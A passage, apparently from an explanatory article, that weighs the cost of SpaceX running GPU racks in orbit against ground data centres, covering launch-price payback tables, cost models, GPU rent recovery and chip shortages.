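| $30 | $64,000 | 1.5 years | 3 days |
| $200 | $430,000 | 10 years | 3 weeks |
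| $500 | $1.1 million | 25 years | under 2 months |
| $1,500 | $3.2 million | 76 years | over 5 months |

The satellite makes little sense as a way to save on electricity. Five years of electricity would cost about $210,000 on the ground, so the launch price would have to fall to about $100 per kilogram for the savings to cover the launch, not counting the radiators and solar panels. It looks much better as a way to get GPUs running sooner, because even an expensive launch could pay for itself within months if the rack would otherwise sit in a warehouse waiting for a power connection.

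Launch is only one of the costs of computing in orbit. In the four independent cost models that Canales reviewed, orbital computing costs from about 1.5 times to over three times as much as computing on Earth. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the license. But SpaceX itself has warned investors that the technology is unproven and may never be commercially viable, according to Reuters reporting cited in Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026).

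At today's rents, SpaceX might be able to bear even three times the hardware cost in orbit. It would recover the cost of Google's GPUs on the ground in four to eight months, before running costs. At one and a half to three times the price, recovery would take six months to two years, still well within a satellite's life. This assumes that rents stay this high until 2028 and that customers will pay as much for a rack that nobody can repair.

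It also assumes that SpaceX has racks to spare. SpaceX warned in its stock market listing filing that it could not secure enough chips, Tom's Hardware reported in June. As long as chips are short, every rack SpaceX launches is one it could have installed in Memphis, so the satellite adds computing capacity only if Memphis lacks the power to run that rack.
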